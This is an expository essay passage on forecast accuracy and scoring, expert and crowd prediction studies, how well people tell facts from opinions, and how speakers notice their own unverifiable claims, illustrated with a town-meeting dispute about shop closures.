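The forecaster can't change the second part by changing her number, and the first part is zero only when f equals p. For the person who says 95%, the first part is 0.35² = 0.1225 and the second is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, for a total of 0.3625. So a forecaster can't improve her expected score by overstating or understating her confidence. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property "proper".

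Saying 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which six claims will come true. Suppose she instead says 80% for five of the claims, four of which come true, and 40% for the other five, two of which come true. She is still perfectly calibrated, but her average falls to 0.20. Forecasters call this ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones resolution. Someone who knows only how often shops close can be well calibrated about the shops in forty towns.

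The Brier score penalizes misplaced certainty less than the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. A forecaster who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which she can't offset however good her other forecasts are.

### How experts' forecasts turned out

Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts for almost twenty years and reported it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to a review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with Dan Gardner, 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism made 82,361 predictions. According to Collins's notes on the 2005 book, Tetlock gave the experts three possible outcomes and had them rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For example, they might rate whether a government would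 lose ground, hold its position or gain at the next election, or which of three ranges economic growth would fall into. This left them little room to argue afterwards about what they had meant.

About 15% of the events that the experts had said had little or no chance of happening did happen, and about 27% of their sure things did not. If a sure thing counts as 100%, their average Brier score on those forecasts was 0.27. They would have scored better by answering "50%" every time (0.25), and better still by answering "73%" (about 0.20).

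Those figures describe the experts' most extreme answers, and people often repeat them as if they showed that experts know nothing. The review says that they did little better than a "dart-throwing chimp". Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues object in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024) that the project never showed that experts were no better than chimps. It did show that they struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields and simple rules that assumed the future would resemble the past. Accuracy also fell for more distant events. But the main project tested forecasts of up to five years, so it couldn't show that longer ones are hopeless.

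Tetlock had also asked small groups some longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he could score forecasts that looked 25 years ahead. All 47 forecasters judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and those in the 1997 group also judged whether certain borders would change. On the nuclear questions, specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On borders, specialists and non-specialists did about equally well (0.097 and 0.092).

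These scores are low partly because most countries don't acquire nuclear weapons and most borders don't move, so a forecaster who says "no change" is nearly always right. Even so, the proliferation specialists, who spent about a minute on each country, beat both that rule and a second one that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, and that a quiet period of history helped.

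### How forecasters explain their misses

In *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), the journalist David Epstein reports that many of the experts in the original project didn't admit to any systematic fault in response to their results. When they had been badly wrong, they said they had nearly been right, and would have been if one small thing had gone differently. Tetlock found that the forecasters who thought they were doing best were often the ones doing worst.

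Such an excuse replaces a checked forecast with a claim that nobody can check. The excuse may still be true, since history could easily have gone another way, and a forecaster who gives events a 70% chance should expect three in ten not to happen. But experts tend to look for near misses only when their forecasts fail, and they rarely mention that a correct forecast almost failed.

In the 25-year study, Tetlock and colleagues dealt with this by rescoring everyone's forecasts against the same alternative histories. They asked colleagues which alternative outcomes had been at least moderately plausible, and the only one was Iran building a bomb before 2022. Rescoring the forecasts as if that had happened slightly increased the specialists' lead over the others. They also imagined a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007. The specialists had done better on forecasts of nuclear war because they thought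 it less likely and it didn't happen. In the imagined history they did worse, with a score of 0.85 against 0.73. So their good record on that question depended on a possible, though perhaps unlikely, war not happening.

Researchers who disagree about forecasting make similar excuses for results that don't fit their views. Tetlock and colleagues describe sceptics, who think long-range forecasting is futile, and "meliorists", who think skill can improve it. Sceptics can attribute experts' successes to luck or easy questions, while meliorists can blame experts' failures on the choice of questions or a lack of training. Neither side has said in advance what result would change its mind, and Tetlock and colleagues propose that both should.

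### Whether people can learn to forecast

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year tournament in which five university teams submitted probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the project's success to training, teamwork, better ways of combining forecasts, and putting roughly the top 2% of forecasters, whom the project called superforecasters, together in elite teams.

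The training is the part ordinary speakers could most easily copy. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the project randomly assigned volunteers to a course of less than an hour or to no training. The course taught them to start with a set of similar past cases, called a comparison class, and ask how often the event had happened in those cases. It also covered averaging independent estimates, changing a forecast as news arrives, and common mistakes such as overconfidence. The trained group's Brier scores were about 10% better than the control group's in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth.

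Forecasters who had an hour's training were still more accurate than untrained ones at the end of each nine-month season, even though people often forget such lessons or fail to apply them. But returning volunteers stayed in their original group and the course changed from year to year, so the four years of results don't show that the effect of a single lesson lasts four years.

Chang and colleagues also found that trained forecasters were more accurate when they said they had used a comparison class. They were less accurate when they said they had reviewed their past mistakes, probably because people mostly do this after a bad forecast. For the shops, using a comparison class would mean looking up how many streets with similar losses were half empty two years later, before thinking about anything peculiar to this street.

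Having taken part before did not by itself make people significantly better at forecasting. Those who returned to the same question and revised their forecasts more often did improve, and *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that the best forecasters regarded forecasting as a skill that takes deliberate practice. The volunteers were not typical, however. In the later years about 83% were men, two-thirds had done some graduate study, and they spent hours each week answering questions about foreign affairs. Someone who makes an offhand forecast at a town hall has less time and different aims.

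Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, question whether the training improved foresight. Forecasting gets easier as the date approaches and more information comes out, so under the usual scoring a forecaster can do better by waiting to give her first answer. Schuler and colleagues rescored 498 questions from the tournament, accounting for timing and counting late errors more heavily because they considered them harder to excuse. By that measure, the training and teamwork may not have helped.

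What this result means depends partly on what the score is for. Someone who wants to identify people with lasting skill may reasonably care most about how they use the information that comes in near the end. But a council that has to decide two years before the outcome needs to know who is accurate early. The reanalysis weakens the claim that an hour's course makes people better at seeing ahead, but not the finding that the course improved the scores the project set out to improve.

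### How accuracy falls with distance

Forecasting records generally show that distant events are harder to predict than near ones, as most people assume. In the 25-year study, errors grew with distance in time on both subjects, but about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. So how far ahead people can predict depends on the subject.

*On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how knowledge of the present can become less useful for forecasting later dates. For many processes, the link between present and future weakens until it is almost nothing, and even the best possible forecaster then does hardly better than somebody who quotes the long-run average. That average may still be informative, but details about the present barely help. A resident who knows which shopkeepers are behind with the rent can use that to predict closures this winter.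 For closures in fifteen years, she would do about as well with a table of how long shops usually last.

Skill at short-range forecasting doesn't guarantee skill at long-range forecasting. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested 28 AI language models on forecasts of quantities in a simulated world, such as treasuries and populations. At the shortest range, models with higher scores for general ability tended to forecast better (a rank correlation of 0.67). At the longest, they tended to forecast worse (−0.42, though the margin of error extends almost to zero). Whether the same is true of people is unknown, but the result is a reason not to judge someone's forecasts for the next decade by the accuracy of her forecasts for last month.

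How far ahead people forecast also affects how confident their forecasts are. On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so people often read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes for 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. In the last hour before a contract closed, Kalshi prices were on average close to the true frequencies. More than a month ahead, they were too near 50%, so likely events happened more often than their prices implied, and unlikely events less often. Given the average distortion at that range, a 70-cent price corresponds to about a 75% chance. The bias toward 50% was strongest in political markets, where a 70-cent price a week before closing corresponded to about an 83% chance.

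Tetlock's experts made the opposite mistake, since the events they considered certain failed to happen too often. The traders may be more modest, but there are other explanations. One is that a trader who buys a distant contract can't use the money in the meantime. If she could earn 5% a year elsewhere, she won't pay more than about 91 cents now for a contract that is certain to pay a dollar in two years. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) sets out a way to correct prices for this delay and test how much of the distortion the correction removes.

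A similar problem can affect people who forecast for points rather than money. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, a question about whether something will happen before 2040 may close early if it happens, but otherwise stays open until 2040. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) points out that a forecaster who cares more about early scores than late ones has a reason to overstate the chance of the event, because a forecast that is too low would hurt her score sooner than one that is too high. The paper reports signs of a small distortion of this kind in Metaculus data and predicts a larger one for questions about the more distant future. It also acknowledges that a bias in how people think about time would produce the same pattern.

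Forecasters also make mistakes when they extend a short-term forecast to a longer period. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Some people add up the yearly chances and get 100%, while others keep the yearly figure of 1%. In the 25-year study, most forecasters who put a risk at 10% or more over five years raised it too little for ten and twenty-five years. These errors matter most for slow dangers, which look negligible in any one year.

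### Why predictions rarely correct the people who make them

People should learn something from a wrong forecast, and those in the tournament sometimes did. Most people who make forecasts in arguments learn much less from being wrong.

Vague wording is one reason. If ten of the forty shops are empty in two years, the resident can say that the street is dying, as she warned, and the owner can say that it is alive, so neither has to change their mind. A vague forecast can also seem more successful over time, since its author may stretch the meaning to fit whatever happens.

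The outcome often comes too late for the person who made the prediction to learn from it. By the time anyone counts the shopfronts, the resident may have moved away, and the council will have moved on to other issues. In 1997 Tetlock asked his forecasters about the risk of nuclear war over the next hundred years. Nobody can finish scoring their answers until 2097, when few if any of the forecasters will be alive.

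One forecast reveals little about a forecaster's judgment, even when the result is clear and prompt. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock described a meeting at which President Obama's advisers estimated the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound. Their answers ran from about 35% to 95%, with a median of about 75%, and Obama remarked that it seemed like a coin flip. Bin Laden was there, so the adviser who said 95% had a squared error of 0.0025 and the one who said 35% had a squared error of 0.4225. But the second may have judged the evidence better, since an event with a 35% chance happens about one time in three. Only a long series of forecasts, which few people in public life leave, could show which adviser to trust.

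After learning how something turned out, people also tend to think that they foresaw it or would have foreseen it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some participants read only the passage, and others were also told how the war supposedly ended. Those told an ending thought it more likely, given the passage, than those who read only the passage did, whichever ending it was. They did so even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know the ending.

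In the same year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth reported how well people remembered their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, students had estimated the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. Some time later, the researchers asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events that they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that they believed had not. Unlike Tetlock's experts, they didn't make excuses for their forecasts, because they didn't realise that their forecasts had been off.

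Intelligence doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. Chang and colleagues cite research in which people with greater cognitive ability reasoned better about probability but were still prone to hindsight bias and overconfidence. Better memory would help only if people had a definite number to remember, and a flat assertion doesn't include one. Two years after the meeting, the resident will have to reconstruct how sure she was when she already knows what happened to the shops. Unless somebody wrote the forecast down, she and the owner may both sincerely remember having been right.

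## Telling facts from unverifiable claims in what others say

The neighbours at the town meeting can't find out tonight whether the resident's claims are true, but they can notice that she is guessing. This should be easier for them than for her, because the guesses are not theirs. Researchers have mostly tested this skill by showing people short written statements and asking whether each is a fact or an opinion.

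### Sorting facts from opinions

In early 2018 the Pew Research Center asked 5,035 adults to classify twelve statements about politics and current events as factual or opinion. *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues, 2018) defined a factual statement as one that objective evidence could prove or disprove, whether or not it was accurate, and an opinion statement as one that reflected the speaker's values and beliefs. Five statements were factual, such as "President Barack Obama was born in the United States", five were opinions, such as "Abortion should be legal in most cases", and two were borderline.

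About 72% of people sorted at least three of the five factual statements correctly, and 78% sorted at least three of the five opinions correctly. Random guessing would achieve this half the time, so Mitchell and colleagues thought the result only a little better than guessing. But 26% of respondents sorted all five factual statements correctly and 35% sorted all five opinions correctly, compared with about 3% expected from guessing. Some people can clearly do the task, and the average doesn't show how much people differ.

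Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, reused the ten clear-cut statements and added two of their own in a 2019 survey of 2,500 Americans. On average, respondents sorted 59.9% of the twelve correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But 45.7% of respondents got six or fewer right, which is no better than chance. If everyone had guessed, about 61% would have scored that low.

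The hardest statement to classify was one of the new ones, that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old. Only 26% recognised it as a statement of fact. It is false, and Mettler and Mondak suspect that many people thought anyone who says it is wrong but entitled to an opinion. The opponent who told the resident "that's just your opinion" made the same mistake.

Some of the official answers are debatable. One statement classed as factual was that ISIS had lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017. Thomas Firey objected that "significant" is a matter of judgment. Mettler and Mondak now agree that the statement is borderline, though they kept it as factual because ISIS had lost 95% of its territory by the end of that year. Pew also classed as an opinion the claim that a $15 minimum wage is essential for the health of the American economy, but that is largely a claim about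 cause and effect, on which economists collect evidence. A respondent who called it factual was marked wrong, but may have thought about it more carefully than one who called it an opinion.

### A prediction among the statements

One of Pew's borderline statements was "Applying additional scrutiny to Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism in the U.S." Mitchell and colleagues put it between the categories because it is a prediction. People can use evidence to argue for or against it, but nobody could settle it, because nobody yet knew what such a policy would do. The resident's forecast is also a prediction, about what will follow from a decision the council hasn't yet taken.

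Of Pew's respondents, 74% called the prediction an opinion and 24% called it factual. This suggests that most listeners can recognise a prediction as something less than an established fact, although respondents didn't always use "opinion" as Pew defined it. Pew also asked whether they agreed with each statement they had called an opinion, and whether they thought each statement they had called factual was accurate.

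| Statement | Pew's category | Called it an opinion | Of those, agreed with it | Of those who called it factual, thought it accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in the United States | Factual | 22% | 25% | 89% |
| Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid are the largest part of the federal budget | Factual | 41% | 17% | 62% |
| Abortion should be legal in most cases | Opinion | 80% | 49% | 85% |
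| Voter fraud has undermined US election results | Borderline | 66% | 30% | 81% |
| More scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism | Borderline (prediction) | 74% | 51% | 82% |

Most people who called a factual statement an opinion disagreed with it, so many of them were probably using "opinion" to mean "I don't believe that". But people who called the prediction about terrorism an opinion were split almost evenly over whether it was right, so many of them must have thought it plausible while recognizing that nobody could prove it.

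Respondents had only two answers to choose from, however, so they had no way to say that the prediction was either true or false but couldn't be checked yet. Pew tested eleven versions of the question before the survey. Some offered three or four answers, but the extra answers only separated accurate statements from inaccurate ones, or opinions that people shared from those they didn't. So the word "opinion" had to cover forecasts, which need evidence, as well as matters of taste, which don't.

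The respondents also knew they had to sort statements, whereas the people in the hall are listening to an argument about a street, and nobody has asked them to decide which of the resident's remarks are guesses. None of the statements from Pew or from Mettler and Mondak was about somebody's motive, so these surveys can't show whether listeners would hear "You only object because you own the car park" as a fact.

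### Mistakes that favour one's own side

Pew found that people in both American parties were more likely to call a statement factual if it suited their side. For example, 89% of Democrats but 63% of Republicans called the statement about Obama's birthplace factual. The claim about the minimum wage appealed more to Democrats, and 37% of them mistook it for a factual statement, compared with 17% of Republicans.

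Mettler and Mondak measured how much of people's error was partisan. Six of their twelve statements suited each party, three of them factual and three opinions. They scored accuracy by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and dividing by twelve, with a minimum of zero, so nine right and three wrong came to 50%. They scored partisan error in the same way, by counting how often people called their own party's claims factual and the other party's claims opinions. Anyone who sorted all twelve correctly would have a partisan error of zero. They called the remaining error unbiased.

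Accuracy averaged 26.9%, partisan error 28.5% and unbiased error 44.6%. Someone guessing at random would score about 11% on each of the first two, so both figures are somewhat too high. People with more education, more cognitive ability, or more knowledge of civics and current events were more accurate, but almost entirely because they made fewer unbiased errors. Their partisan error was about the same as everyone else's. Partisan error was higher among people who felt much warmer towards their own party's politicians than towards the other party's, especially among Republicans. A well-informed audience would therefore make fewer random mistakes about the resident's speech, but supporters of the closure might still hear her guesses as facts.

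Some of these people may not have meant what they said. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair (2025) suspected that people who dislike a statement call it an opinion because nobody has asked them whether they agree with it. They compare this to a restaurant with excellent food and terrible service. Diners asked to rate only the food may mark it down because of the service, but will rate it more fairly if they can complain about the service first. To test their suspicion, Graham and Yair ran four experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel. They asked some participants whether a statement was accurate, or whether they agreed with it, before asking them to classify it.

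This narrowed the gap between political camps. Graham and Yair estimate that insincere answers had inflated the gap by about 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel, so a true ten-point gap in the United States would have looked like fifteen or sixteen points. But people did not get better at sorting overall, because two effects roughly cancelled out. The extra question improved the accuracy of participants who had knowingly given a wrong answer to make a point, and reduced the accuracy of those who had given the right answer only because it suited their side.

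Saying that these people answered insincerely is a claim about their minds, and there is another explanation. When Pew tried its question without explaining it, some people thought it was a quiz about whether the statements were true, and others thought it asked whether they agreed. Graham and Yair's extra question may simply have made the task clearer. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), a review of research on such answers, calls the evidence for insincerity on divisive political matters "limited and ambiguous". In a later experiment, Graham offered some people $2 for correctly guessing economic figures that were not yet public, so that they couldn't look them up. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports that insincerity did not explain the partisan differences there.

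In three experiments on gun policy, corrections worked less well when the original message mixed factual claims with opinions. The third experiment suggested that people who failed to separate the two could have done so but were defending their views. If the same is true of the people in the hall, explaining to the resident's supporters how a fact differs from a guess would not be enough, because they would also have to want to apply that distinction to what she says.

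Europeans did worse on a similar task. In July 2019, 6,643 people in ten countries sorted six statements about the European Union as fact or opinion. They got an average of 3.4 right, compared with the three expected from guessing. Only 42% recognised "Climate change is one of the biggest challenges for the EU today" as an opinion. People on the left and the right did about equally well, though it is unclear which side each statement suited.

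Someone might take a guess for a fact because they are bad at telling the two apart, or because they call statements factual more readily than others do. The European results also bear on this distinction. People who trusted the news media more, or were more interested in EU politics, called more statements of both kinds factual, but were no better at telling the two kinds apart. They therefore did better on the facts, worse on the opinions, and about as well as others overall. People who rated themselves as good at telling accurate from false information did no better than those who didn't.

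### Whether training helps

For *Is That Even Checkable?* (2017), Merpert, Furman and colleagues gave 3,357 people in Argentina an extract from a fictional political speech and asked which of its eight statements contained checkable facts. They got 69% right. Men, younger people, university graduates and people who work with data, such as researchers, did better. People did slightly worse, depending on their politics, when the statements came from named politicians.

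Merpert and colleagues also ran a randomised test of an online training session, about 15 minutes of examples and explanations. The training improved scores by a statistically significant amount, but in an experiment of that size even a small improvement can be significant. So short a lesson could plausibly work, since Pew found that people understood the task better when the question explained the two categories. Some of what looks like poor judgment is probably unfamiliarity with the definitions, which a few examples can correct. Bias towards one's own party seems harder to correct, because years of education hardly reduced it among Mettler and Mondak's respondents.

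### Trusting the person who admits ignorance

People who can tell that a claim is unverifiable may still be more impressed by someone who makes it than by someone who admits to not knowing. Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil tested this with children and adults in *The better part of not knowing* (2015). Participants read or heard a question and the answers of two self-described experts. One gave an exact number, and the other said, "I don't know because it is not possible to answer that question precisely." Participants then chose the better expert.

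For questions with answers that people could know, such as how many keys a piano has, every age group usually chose the expert who gave the number. Other questions asked for impossible precision, such as the number of leaves in Yellowstone National Park. On those, 90% of the time adults chose the expert who admitted ignorance. Children in the fourth to sixth grades, who averaged about ten and a half years old, did so 74% of the time, and children in kindergarten and first grade, mostly aged five to seven, did so about 28% of the time.

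The young children had some sense that nobody could count the leaves. In a second experiment, Kominsky and colleagues first asked participants to rate how hard it would be to find out various answers, from 1 (easy) to 900 (hard). Five- and six-year-olds gave the impossible questions an average of 557 and the answerable ones 371. Yet when they chose between experts on nearly the same impossible questions, they picked the one who admitted ignorance only 24% of the time, compared with 83% for adults. Once age was taken into account, children who rated the impossible questions as harder were no more likely to reject the confident expert. Kominsky and colleagues suggest that young children have trouble combining what they know about the question with how sure the speaker sounds.

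Predictions produced the same pattern as impossible counts in the longer 2016 version of *The better part of not knowing*. *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?* (Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues, 2025) replaced the experts with smart speakers. For example, when asked what the most popular boys' name would be in three years, one speaker replied that it would "definitely" be Blaise, and the other said nobody could know the future. From about the age of eight, most children preferred the second speaker. For impossible counts, most did not prefer the speaker that admitted ignorance until about ten, perhaps because children expect a machine to be good at counting. The parents preferred the admission of ignorance about equally for both kinds of question.

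These results don't show that adults at a public meeting would prefer a cautious speaker to the resident. Kominsky and colleagues chose questions that adults already recognised as impossible to answer, and they say it is unclear how well adults recognise such questions in everyday life. Most people know that nobody has counted the leaves in Yellowstone, but few know how accurately anyone can forecast shop closures. If they asked an expert, they would have to trust the expert's own judgement of how accurate such forecasts can be.

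The expert who admitted ignorance also gave a reason, and the confident expert was there for comparison. If a councillor only says "I don't know", listeners may conclude that she hasn't looked into the matter. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* raises another difficulty with the design, which is that participants had to choose one of two people, so it is unclear whether they were rewarding caution or penalising overconfidence. In that work, children of about five could already use a speaker's record, and thought less of someone who had been confident without good reason, but the resident's neighbours may not know her record.

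### What fact-checkers can check

Professional fact-checkers first have to decide whether a claim can be checked. The Journal FactCheck's *How do I know when a claim can be fact-checked?* (2024), a guide from an Irish news site, says that claims about things that haven't happened yet can't be. It also rules out "Ireland's obesity rate is not good enough", because nobody has defined "good enough". "Ireland's obesity rate is increasing" becomes checkable once the speaker specifies the dates. When Leo Varadkar, then Ireland's deputy prime minister, said in 2022 that his government had done "a lot more" than the British government about the cost of living, the FactCheck team asked his office what he meant before assessing the claim.

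Fact-checkers have not always been so strict. In "The Epistemology of Fact Checking" (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler criticised American fact-checkers for rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events had happened, and for judging disputed claims about causes. They also objected to giving a single rating to a sentence that contains several claims, as the resident's does. They thought these practices came from a belief that political facts are never ambiguous, which leaves fact-checkers to conclude that any politician who disagrees with them is lying.

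President Obama's promise that people who liked their health insurance could keep it shows why facts can be hard to separate from unverifiable claims. The website PolitiFact rated it "True" in 2008, when he was a candidate, and "Half True" in 2009. In 2013, after insurers cancelled millions of policies, PolitiFact named it "Lie of the Year". The promise was both a fair description of Obama's proposal and a forecast of what insurers would do. In 2008 a fact-checker could check the description against his published plan, but could only estimate whether the forecast would come true.

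Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, replied to Uscinski and Butler in "Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking" (2015). She argued that they had taken examples from outlets that did not check facts regularly, and had generalised from anecdotes without counting how often the faults occurred. She also presented evidence that different fact-checkers mostly reach the same verdicts. Uscinski answered that year that agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since fact-checkers might agree only because they share political views. He added that she had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about causes.

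Agreement is some evidence for a claim if the people or methods that agree would be likely to make different mistakes. Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, observed 22 people checking statistical claims in an article with an AI tool, tables and charts. Participants trusted the AI more when several of the tools gave the same result. This was partly reasonable, but every tool could draw on the same dataset, so their agreement would not have exposed an error in the data. Fact-checkers rating a prediction have the same problem, because until the event happens they can compare their verdicts only with one another's.

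Uscinski is right about that, but a rule against checking any claim about causes or the future would be too strict. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about causes, and a fact-checker can safely rate it true. A total solar eclipse will cross southern Spain in August 2027, and anyone who denies it contradicts calculations that astronomers have tested many times. The Journal FactCheck's rule makes sense for political promises, but only because nobody has a reliable way to predict them. A fact-checker couldn't rate the resident's forecast true or false tonight either, but he could report how many shops have closed on that street and similar ones, so that readers could see how much support the forecast has.

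Fact-checkers can also make unverifiable claims. A statement is a lie only if the speaker believed it to be false, so PolitiFact's label "Lie of the Year" is a claim about his beliefs. The cancelled policies showed that Obama's promise was false, but to show that he had lied, PolitiFact would have needed evidence of what he believed when he made it.

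## Noticing unverifiable claims in one's own speech

The resident's neighbours can ask whether she is guessing. She could ask too, but the question would have to occur to her, and she already believes what she is saying. Whether someone in her position "reliably notices" her guesses depends on how well she can tell them from things she knows, and on how strongly she has to suspect that she is guessing before she says so.

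### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose an observer writes down 20 claims that the resident makes in one evening and checks what evidence she had for each. The resident had good evidence for 12, and the other 8 were guesses. She hedged 3 of the guesses and 1 of the well-supported claims.

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s partly to describe how radar operators pick out echoes from noise, offers a way to analyse this record. It assumes that each claim gives her some sense, faint or strong, that she might be guessing. Guesses give her a stronger sense on average, but some guesses feel solid and some facts feel shaky. She hedges when the sense is stronger than a certain threshold. If the strengths in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, her sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

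sensitivity = z(3/8) − z(1/12) ≈ −0.32 − (−1.38) ≈ 1.06

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it. A sensitivity of 0 would mean that she hedged guesses no more often than facts. Hers is 1.06, so she can partly tell them apart. But her threshold for hedging is 1.38 standard deviations above the average for things she knows, and the average guess is only 1.06 above that average, so she doesn't hedge a typical guess.

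The table compares her with three other speakers who make the same 20 claims.

| Speaker | Guesses hedged (of 8) | Known things hedged (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| The resident | 3 | 1 |
| Same sensitivity, with a threshold halfway between the two averages | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity of 2, with as few needless hedges as the resident | 5.9 | 1 |
| No sensitivity, hedging half of everything | 4 | 6 |

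If her threshold is the problem, she already has the information and needs a reason to use it. A reminder might be enough, or a chairman who doesn't treat "I think" as weakness. She would then hedge more of the things she knows, but she would also tell her listeners when she is guessing most of the time. If her sensitivity is the problem, a reminder would only make her more like the last speaker, whose hedges tell listeners nothing. She would need an outside check, such as a note of where she learned each thing or a neighbour who asks where she learned it.

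Twenty claims are too few to measure one speaker's sensitivity reliably. Her estimated sensitivity would have been 1.38 if she had hedged one more guess, and 0.65 if she had hedged one more of the things she knew. Hedges are also an imperfect measure of noticing, because a speaker may notice that she is guessing and not say so.

Researchers who study metacognition, people's knowledge of their own thinking, make a similar distinction. *Knowing that you know that you know?* says people show metacognitive sensitivity when they are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* calls this relative accuracy and contrasts it with calibration, or absolute accuracy. Someone who is 99% sure of her right answers and 95% sure of her wrong ones has some sensitivity. But if half her answers are wrong, she is also very overconfident and would probably state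 them all without hedging.

### Why a guess can feel like an observation

In "Naive Realism in Everyday Life" (1996), the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward argued that people ordinarily assume they see the world as it is, and so expect other reasonable people with the same information to agree with them. When someone doesn't, they conclude that he is uninformed, unreasonable or biased. A speaker who thinks this way sees no reason to hedge "he only objects because he owns the car park", because she takes it to be a fact about the man.

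Ross and Ward illustrated the idea with an experiment from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral thesis. She asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half the songs, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and failed to allow for how little of it reached the listeners, though any of them would have agreed, if asked, that nobody else could hear it.

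People also forget which things they were told and which they inferred. In "Sentence Memory" (1972), John Bransford, Richard Barclay and Jeffery Franks read people sentences such as "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." Later, people often thought they had heard that the fish swam beneath *it*, the log. They made this mistake much less often when the original turtles had rested beside the log, because then the fish need not pass under the log. So they had remembered the scene, including an inference from it, and not the words. The inference about the fish was safe. If the same thing happens with unsafe inferences, the resident may remember next week that the owner spoke against the plan in order to protect his takings, without remembering that she supplied the motive herself.

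### The bias blind spot

People know that bias exists, and they often notice it in others. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described eight well-known biases to 24 Stanford students, such as taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. The students rated how strongly they showed each one on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("strongly"). They gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. The gap was smaller when a second group of 30 compared themselves with their classmates (5.05 against 5.85). In a later study, only one of 661 participants claimed to be more biased than average. Carey Morewedge, a co-author of that study, said that people "seem to have no idea how biased they are" (*Almost Everyone Believes They Are Less Biased Than Their Peers*, The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2015).

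The Stanford students admitted to some bias, since 5 on their scale meant "somewhat". But in "Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot" (2005), Joyce Ehrlinger, Thomas Gilovich and Lee Ross found that people were readier to think themselves biased in general than in any specific instance. They also found that people regard their own connection to an issue as a source of insight, and an opponent's as a source of bias. The resident may feel that living on the street helps her understand what is happening to it, while the owner's car park only clouds his judgment.

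In their second experiment, Pronin and colleagues asked 91 students to rate themselves against other Stanford students on qualities such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. After reading that 70–80% of people do this, the students said how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) thought they had been too generous, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest. Some of them were no doubt right. But if the 91 were typical of Stanford, at most 45 could have been above the middle of the group, so at least 34 of the 79 had placed themselves too high.

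In a third experiment, pairs of strangers took a test of "social intelligence" and received invented scores, one high and one low. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the person with the high score thought the test more valid than the person with the low score did. The researchers then described this self-serving tendency and showed both people both sets of scores and ratings. In those 15 pairs, people thought their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion of the test more than their own score had influenced their own opinion (4.30 against 3.57 on a seven-point scale). When the question used "self-protective" instead of asking about influence, the difference was not statistically significant.

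The original samples were small, but the main results have held up. Close replications with students in Hong Kong and several hundred Americans again found the gap between self and others, and in the largest replication only 18% of 621 people admitted that they had overrated themselves. Pronin and colleagues had found no gap for shortcomings that people can hardly miss in themselves, such as procrastination. The larger samples, however, showed a gap for those too, but a smaller one.

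The usual explanation for the gap is the introspection illusion, which may also be why people think they understand others better than others understand them. *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) describes a woman who finds a man called Rodger attractive and thinks he speaks well. She searches her memory for signs that his looks affected her opinion of his speaking and finds none. She can't search the mind of her friend Joan, who also admires Rodger's speeches, so she goes by Joan's behaviour and decides that Joan is probably smitten. Both women may be equally biased but, as Kelly would expect, introspection can't reveal it, because such influences leave no memory.

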